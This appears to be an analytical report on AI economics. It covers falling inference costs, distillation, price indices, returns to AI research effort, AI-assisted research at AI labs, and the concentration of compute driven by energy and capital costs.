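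| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open models, divided by 1.43 for hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The steps between the rows give the other contributions. On GPQA Diamond, 5.3 is the product of 1.15 for competition, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for algorithms, so algorithms account for 70% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. On the mock AIME, competition would have to account for a factor of 2.5, and the algorithms' share drops to 48%. But some of that 2.5 may come from closed models having improved their efficiency at mathematics more than open ones did.

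Gundlach and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in the hardware figure. They assume that costs fall by 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. But according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which would be a factor of 1.30. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, since algorithms improve by about 3.5× a year with 1.30 and by about 3.1× with the newer estimate of 1.49 for AI chips.

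The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model in their data, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. They explain that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't test. This is a reasonable defence, since a customer who wants a cheap score would ignore those models. But it means that the figure of 3× a year describes only the most economical open models. The 90% intervals are also wide, from about 1.5× to 7× or 8×.

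Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8× a year, which suggests slower progress than they estimated.

The 3× estimate measures software progress in the broad sense, since it includes gains from better data and smaller models. It is well above the improvement in chip performance per dollar and near the low end of the estimates for training. It is also close to the growth in the world's total AI computing capacity, about 3.3× a year, so software and hardware have roughly kept pace if hardware progress includes growth in total capacity.

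### Smaller models and distillation

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses a tenth as many parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. Making the smaller model good enough is difficult, and distillation is one of the main ways to do it. The small model learns to imitate the large model's answers, and it can also train on the probabilities that the large model gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone because they show which alternatives were nearly as likely.

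The developer pays for the large model's answers once and saves money on every later query. If producing the small model costs $1 million and each query then costs a cent less, the developer breaks even after 100 million queries.

New small models have lowered prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of the price of a given capability and found that it fell in steps, in the months when new models arrived. The largest monthly fall was in September 2025, and Zhu attributes 43% of it to GPT-5 nano and 21% to GPT-5 mini, the two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

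It is harder to say how much of this is due to distillation. Gundlach and colleagues name it as a possible reason why costs fell by a factor of 31 a year at the highest GPQA scores and only 1.7 at the lowest. Another possible reason is the use of mixture-of-experts models. Among open models, these were often the cheapest way to get high scores, while dense models were cheaper for low scores. But the mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

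A small model may do better on tests than in use. Benchmark questions tend to be short and self-contained, and a large model can write many practice questions in the same style for a small model to train on. Real work is more varied and often depends on obscure facts, which small models have little room to store.

In real use, mistakes also cost money. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checks and human approval, and probably falls much more slowly than 13× a year. Suppose a small model is priced at 0.1 cents per task and gets 80% right, a large one is priced at 10 cents and gets 95% right, and each mistake costs $1 to find and fix. The small model's price is 100 times lower, but with mistakes included it costs about 20 cents per task on average, compared with 15 cents for the large one.

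### Price per token and price per task

The cost of an answer can rise even when the price per token falls. If the price drops from $10 to $2 per million tokens but the model writes 5,000 tokens per answer instead of 500, the cost of each answer rises from half a cent to one cent.

Zhu's price index combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the token prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year. But new models offered more capability for a similar price, so the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

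That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, far below 13. One reason is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always takes the cheapest option. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the cheapest token price among models above Zhu's capability thresholds fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The two studies also cover different years and scores, and Zhu's token prices don't reflect any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

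Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, whether or not anyone uses it. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, a similar index fell about 7-fold a year, and about 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to heavily used models. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models people used became cheaper much faster than the full set of listings did.

Even the 40% may be too high, because newer models may have seen some test questions during training. Of the nine linking benchmarks that Zhu could check, six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with such leakage. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated annual price decline from 40% to 29%. With a method that treats the capability estimates as exact, the estimate went from 59% to 32%. So two sets of benchmarks can rank models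 almost identically and still give different estimates of how fast a given capability is getting cheaper.

For the price per completed task, the direction of the trend depends on the method and the months it covers:

| Method | Period | Yearly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit to all the months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
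| Thirteen-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, so these data can't show whether completed work became cheaper or more expensive. Zhu had reported a per-task result in August 2026 and withdrew it in November. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so it can't confirm or refute the 13× figure.

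### The rising cost of the best models

Matching old results became cheaper, but the cost of running the best model on each benchmark grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. That estimate is based on only a few record-setting models per benchmark. The best models have become larger and write much more before they answer. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, the record costs 10 times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

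Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant running cost. Among the most economical models, the odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, but only about 2.0 with the cost held constant. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of that improvement accompanied higher spending on inference, compared with about 15% on the mock AIME. They suggest that mathematics gained more from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. But it often raises the running cost indirectly, because models trained this way tend to write longer answers.

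## Whether algorithms could improve without more computing power

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to Grace's figures by asking why algorithms and hardware seem to improve at similar rates (within a factor of two). He noted that huge companies make chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups devise algorithms, mostly for their own special problems. If hardware growth drives algorithmic progress, a slowdown in chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

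Hanson considered several common causes of progress in hardware and algorithms. Digital technologies might simply improve faster than others, better software tools might speed up work on both, or new algorithms might make each generation of chips possible. He found none of these convincing. He preferred the explanation that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but many are hard to explore without a lot of computing power, so cheaper hardware lets researchers try more of them. He later added a second version, in which people already know better methods that work better only on bigger machines. The Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, fits the second version well.

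Chips stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another, but they kept gaining processors that work in parallel. If the theory is right, algorithms that run in parallel should keep improving while step-by-step ones slow down. Linear programming fits this prediction, since Bixby saw little progress there after 2004, about when clock speeds stalled. But this is weak support, because it is only one case and the field may have run out of easy gains.

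Research effort, which Hanson didn't list, could also explain the similarity. As computers became more useful, more people worked on both chips and algorithms. If effort is the main cause, algorithms could keep improving on fixed hardware as long as the research workforce kept growing.

The similarity may also partly reflect which cases people chose. Hanson himself quotes Grace's warning that her physics simulations were "selected after the fact" to show gains from software. In Sherry and Thompson's much larger catalogue, the rates ranged from almost nothing to more than elevenfold a year, so there may be no common rate to explain. AI methods in particular may still depend on growing hardware.

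### The compute that past innovations needed

One way to find out is to estimate how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in modern models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total FLOP used in development and the speed of the hardware.

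Barnett then considered which innovations a limit on compute would have blocked. One hypothetical cap held total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, and another held the hardware to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Even caps this strict could have allowed half of the innovations, and he concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The second cap is looser than it sounds, because eight H100s need only roughly a week to do as much calculation as GPT-2's training required, and a researcher could run them for years.

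Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, however, because a count gives the same weight to a method that saves 5% of computing power and one that saves 90%. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the gain they measured. The sample also includes only methods that succeeded, and researchers limited to small tests might have found the same ideas without knowing which would still work in a large model.

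Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, the compute needed to develop them doubled each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. Over five years, those rates amount to a 32-fold rise for the innovations and a 3,125-fold rise for the training runs, so developing a new method seems to take much less compute than it once did relative to training the models that use it.

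### Returns to research effort

Economists who study whether software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips use a model of research first developed for other industries. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a simple version. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by its efficiency, and E the amount of research effort. Leaving out constants:

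growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort (E) speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software (A) improves. With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays constant while A rises, so growth slows.

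Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough researchers to make the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. The table includes cases on both sides of 1, and in each the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. The first two columns use invented values, and the last uses averages that Chan and colleagues take from earlier work on three areas of AI.

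| | λ = 0.8, β = 1 (r = 0.8) | λ = 1, β = 1 (r = 1) | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r = 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 15.7 months | 4.5 months | 12 days |
| First nine doublings together | 75 months | 40.5 months | 17 months |

In the last case, progress is more than ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a frontier training run can take three months or more, so developers would need ways to improve a model without retraining it. Some such methods exist. The acceleration would have to end, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

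The workforce in this scenario could be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models in one set of research tests wrote about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

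The equation leaves out two things that could hold all those researchers back. One is the work that AI can't do. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output when AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute to run on:

maximum output = human output × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If α is 90% and the tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0), output can rise at most tenfold. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the limit is about 370-fold. Tadepalli also leaves out the other missing input, compute for experiments.

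### Estimates of r

Tadepalli collects published estimates alongside a new one:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition, two studies | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate for frontier AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. These studies also have to use rough proxies for research effort. For example, the language-model estimate comes from a study that uses the number of authors who published in a field.

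For his own estimate of r, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at AI companies. Efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The efficiency rate relies mainly on the inference estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, pooled with three estimates from training. Replacing this rate with other training estimates changes r considerably. The 1.57× a year measured in small models with newer data and recipes gives an r of about 0.5, and the 6× a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 2.1.

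Besides efficiency, Tadepalli's condition requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the calculation suggests that it probably is doing so. Both requirements are met in 49% of the simulations, which draw each uncertain number from a range of published values. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of runaway progress. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

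A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a study may therefore attribute to researchers progress that more compute made possible, especially with methods that help only at scale, and so overestimate r. To illustrate the bias with a hypothetical case, suppose efficiency grew by Tadepalli's 2.5× a year, experiment compute grew fivefold a year, and researchers and compute contributed equally. Doubling the researchers while holding compute fixed would then produce only about 0.37 doublings of efficiency, instead of 1.07.

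Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, so they miss gains from reasoning training and from better tools for AI agents. A more capable AI may also be worth more than the extra copies of a weaker one that the model includes. Nobody knows whether these effects are larger than the bias from compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at present conditions instead of assuming full automation. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points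 a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold productivity gain each year, and 15% to about sevenfold.

Even the 9% is a rough figure based on how much engineers reportedly gain from AI. An engineer who writes code much faster may not make discoveries much faster. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not happening now, but think the effect is getting stronger.

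### What AI-assisted research has delivered

AI already finds better algorithms for some problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve made one part of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened training by only 1%, because that part takes about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve needs a quick, automatic test of every candidate, which is easy to write for matrix multiplication but not for an idea whose benefit appears only in a huge model.

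The evidence from inside AI companies is self-reported. Anthropic says that on a test of making training code run faster, the speed-up its models achieved rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold. Such a large gain may partly reflect slow starting code, as with Leiserson's matrix program, and a company whose code is already well tuned can't speed it up 52-fold. Anthropic also says AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. But in September the company said it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace.

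These findings are compatible because a company could automate a quarter of its research without doubling its speed. If AI handles 26% of the work, Tadepalli's formula caps research output at 1.35 times the human level when σ is 0, and 2.2 times when σ is 0.61, even with unlimited AI labour. The formula doesn't account for AI speeding up the other 74% by assisting people, which it can also do.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour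 research tasks*.

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The same article reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

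OpenAI's greater use of AI agents hasn't yet produced an equally large rise in capability. By October OpenAI was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version. The two versions may not be fully comparable, and research done in October would take time to reach a finished model.

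OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees a sharper acceleration in another measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen. Their loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, and the fall became much steeper in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Either way, the series reflects both better methods and larger models, so it can't show what OpenAI would have achieved on fixed hardware.

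Sceptics think forecasts of automated research rely too heavily on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than test problems. He finds that, in OpenAI's data, the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts implied. The data cover only a few months and depend on which tasks people delegated, but they are closer to actual research than benchmark scores are.

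### Could a shortage of compute stop it?

One argument that compute is the bottleneck is that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. If a convincing test has to use, say, a tenth of the compute of a frontier run, a fixed stock of chips allows only so many tests a year, however many AI researchers there are. More efficient algorithms wouldn't allow more tests, because they would improve the frontier model too, and a convincing test would still need a tenth of its compute. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu which suggests, from limited data, that runaway progress through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with frontier runs.

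Researchers at OpenAI seem to find compute scarce. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown a lot, so agents may explain only part of the increase. When new security rules restricted work on Astra that month, its compute allocation in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the compute Astra lost, as one would expect if researchers had more experiments planned than they had compute to run.

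OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its compute, which suggests they value a given share of compute somewhat more than the same share of colleagues. The question was hypothetical and covered only a short period.

The opposing case is that researchers can learn a great deal from small experiments. Scaling laws already let them use small models to predict how much larger ones will perform, and better research could improve those predictions. Barnett's figures suggest that experiments have not had to grow as fast as frontier training runs. If a useful test only has to reach a fixed level of capability, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs. Choosing tests well also saves compute, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict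 better than human experts which research ideas will work.

Some advances need hardly any experiments. Strassen found his method by mathematics alone, and Pachocki says that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He expects that AI could uncover many of them, perhaps as soon as 2027. OpenAI has seen something similar in mathematics, where answers to long-standing questions came in quick succession after it upgraded a model. Unlike proofs, though, most claims about how to train a large model can't be checked without training one.

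Barnett's evidence strongly suggests that algorithms would keep improving on fixed hardware, at least while there are still ideas that take little compute to test. It is much less certain that they could improve at close to the present rate, because no one has observed frontier research without rapidly growing compute. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how large an experiment has to be before its result holds in a frontier model. The answer would matter more if limits on electricity or capital slowed the growth of compute.

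## How energy and cost limit who can compute at the largest scale

Limits on electricity and capital could slow the growth of compute and determine who takes part in it. Computing power may become concentrated because frontier developers want more compute each year than better chips supply for the same money and electricity, so they have to spend more and use more power. At that scale, both capital and power come in large units that take years to arrange, so fewer and fewer institutions can compute at the frontier.

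### Growth that better chips don't cover

The compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If operations per joule improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the energy each run needs grows by:

5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 a year

That is about a 600-fold increase over five years. The factor of 1.4 is slightly high, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured 1.34 for leading machines.

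Power grows more slowly than energy, because developers also spread the calculation over longer runs. If runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, their power draw grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. The power draw of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly still, doubling each year as mentioned earlier, partly because training compute grew more slowly over the years that Pilz and colleagues studied.

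Suppose a university has the same budget every year. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year as chips improve, so after five years the budget buys about seven times as much compute. But the largest training run grows 3,125-fold in that time, so the largest run the university can afford shrinks relative to it by a factor of more than 400.

The university is still better off in absolute terms, because a task of fixed size gets cheaper every year. The pressure comes from developers choosing to run ever larger tasks. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the cost of compute is falling fast but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. If larger models stopped being worth their cost, developers would stop building them and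 the gap would begin to close.

### What a gigawatt costs

People in the industry describe data centres by their power, and a gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the lifetimes of the servers and buildings, adds the cost of capital, and gets a total of $8.5 billion a year, of which operating costs are about 11%.

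Electricity is only part of the operating cost. Epoch AI's model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

Electricity is 7% of the total cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 7%. How long the servers last matters much more. The data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if they lasted three years and about $7 billion a year if they lasted seven.

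The $38 billion comes from a model of a hypothetical site, but recent loans suggest it is about right. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The buildings cost $10.6 billion per gigawatt, which brings the total to around $45 billion per gigawatt.

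Capital is therefore the cost that excludes most institutions, but a lack of electricity can still stop a project because the servers can't run without it. The capital costs in Epoch AI's model come to about $630 million a month, slightly more than a year of electricity. A company with idle servers could pay double for electricity for a year to start a month earlier, and roughly break even. This helps explain why the largest proposed campuses plan to build their own off-grid power supply, as Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports, although building one would probably add to the $38 billion.

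### From national laboratories to companies

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. At the start of that period, governments owned the largest machines and used them for many kinds of science. By the end, the share of total performance in the data owned by companies had risen from less than 40% to about 80%, while the public share had fallen from about 60% to 15%.

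| System | Date | Power | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2019 | 13 MW | US government |
| Frontier | 2022 | 40 MW | US government |
| Colossus 1 | March 2025 | 300 MW | xAI |
| New Carlisle | November 2026 | 1,037 MW | Amazon, for Anthropic |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Unlike the first three, it excludes cooling.

The leading company machines grew in performance by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the leading public ones by 1.9. Over six years, this difference compounds to about a factor of eight. Colossus 1 cost about $7 billion, compared with about $200 million for Summit and about $600 million for each of the most expensive government machines. Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to money from commercial AI, which paid for larger machines that produced better models and attracted more investment.

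The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. That is a serious gap, but it probably doesn't explain the shift toward company ownership. Companies disclose less about their machines than governments do, so their true share may be even higher.

Growth has been faster since then. Pilz and colleagues' trend implied that the leading machine in June 2026 would have the computing power of 500,000 H100 chips. The largest site by computing power, SpaceX's Colossus 2, now has more than twice that. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of about 3.3 a year. Four rival companies, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, have held the record in that time. The largest planned data centre on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

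### Who can pay

Four companies do much of the building. The table combines spending figures from the *Financial Times*, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, with the plans collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
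|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together they spent $207 billion in the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Some of this paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most went on chips and data centres.

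Even these companies are reaching the limits of their own cash. They have been selling shares and issuing unprecedented amounts of debt, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Investors are also becoming less patient. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

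The companies that train the best-known models face similar bills. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and made an operating loss.

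Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.9 billion of that went on training, research and internal use, and about $2.4 billion on serving customers. This makes entry harder for new developers, who have to pay for research before they have any customers.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier models, so concentration at the frontier doesn't mean that a few AI developers use nearly all AI chips. Many small companies still rent a few chips.

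### Power connections, permits and memory chips

Even a company with enough money can't build a data centre immediately. Developers have announced more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts since 2021, according to Uptime Institute, but an announcement doesn't guarantee a supply of electricity. A site needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, along with permits, transformers and a construction crew. Few sites have all of these, so other companies can't quickly match a developer who controls one.

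Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on growth. If their trend continues, the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, and its developer would probably face equipment shortages, slow permits and local opposition. Delays already affect the largest companies. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. The first building opened 20 months later with 42 megawatts, and the site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026. Epoch AI expects 351 megawatts in early 2028. Data centres can therefore grow one building at a time, which makes them more divisible than the argument for concentration suggests, but each step is slow and costs billions of dollars.

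Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Horinger draws 18% as much electric power, so it gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt. The gap in computing power comes partly from the size of the site and partly from its chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Huawei can't make equivalents in large numbers.

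Cheap electricity in Inner Mongolia cannot make up for Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. This memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two factors for 2028 shows that Huawei's output of computing power would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

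### Universities

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, describes how universities fell behind industry at the frontier of AI research. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. About 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

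The gap in computing power has since widened. El Capitan, a US government machine, had 22% of the performance of Colossus 1 in March 2025, which would be roughly 4% of the performance of Colossus 2. Academic researchers can rent chips, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive for them. At Epoch AI's cost figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, a $10 million grant would pay for about 1.2 megawatts for a year, roughly a thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. The grant would buy less from a commercial landlord, who would charge more than cost.

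Much academic research doesn't need a frontier machine, but the small-model experiments described earlier show that extrapolating from small models to the ones companies use is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues add that academics have often scrutinized AI independently, and that companies share less about their research. Universities can still study commercial models from outside, but they depend on the developers for access.

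### Mainframes, personal computers and the cloud

Computing has concentrated and dispersed before. In the 1950s the computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. Under this rule, later known as Grosch's law, a machine that costs ten times as much does 100 times the work. Ten organisations with $1 million each would therefore get ten times as much computing each by sharing a $10 million machine as by buying their own smaller ones. Many organisations shared mainframes, by sending jobs to a computing bureau or by connecting to one machine from many terminals.

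The microprocessor, which put a whole processor on one chip, ended this advantage. Manufacturers could make millions of identical chips and spread the design cost over all of them, so small computers became cheaper per operation than large ones. In 1985 Phillip Ein-Dor found that Grosch's law still held among machines of the same class, but that a buyer did best with the least powerful class that could do the job.

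Personal computers could replace shared mainframes because operations had become cheap and most people needed far fewer of them than a mainframe could perform. Writing a letter or planning a household budget takes about the same amount of calculation each year, so once a desktop computer could handle these tasks, people had little reason to share a larger machine. With their own computers, they also didn't have to wait in a queue or ask permission.

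Computing became more centralised again after Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006. Fast networks had made distance less important, and a provider with many customers could keep its machines busier than any one customer could. But the cloud concentrated the ownership of computers more than their use, since a small firm could rent a large machine for an afternoon.

Unlike a mainframe buyer under Grosch's law, an AI developer with 100,000 chips doesn't get ten times as many training operations per dollar as one with 10,000, because both buy much the same chips. Developers build huge sites because their training jobs are huge. Size does bring some savings in running models for users, since a chip can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many requests, and a large provider has enough requests to take advantage of this.

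If the comparison holds, frontier training will spread to more organizations once the largest training run worth doing stops growing faster than operations per dollar. Runs of a fixed size are already spreading because they keep getting cheaper. Better chips alone would cut the cost of a training run from $100 million today to about $14 million in five years.

### Renting, public machines and new entrants

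Renting data centres has let AI developers work at the frontier without building everything themselves. Anthropic is the main user of a data centre that Amazon owns in New Carlisle, and OpenAI uses one that Oracle owns in Abilene, Texas.

Renting at this scale still requires large commitments. Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. It has committed to spending about $895 billion in total, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. A company that rents computing capacity avoids paying for the buildings up front, but it takes on years of debt-like payment obligations, and few institutions can credibly promise to meet them.

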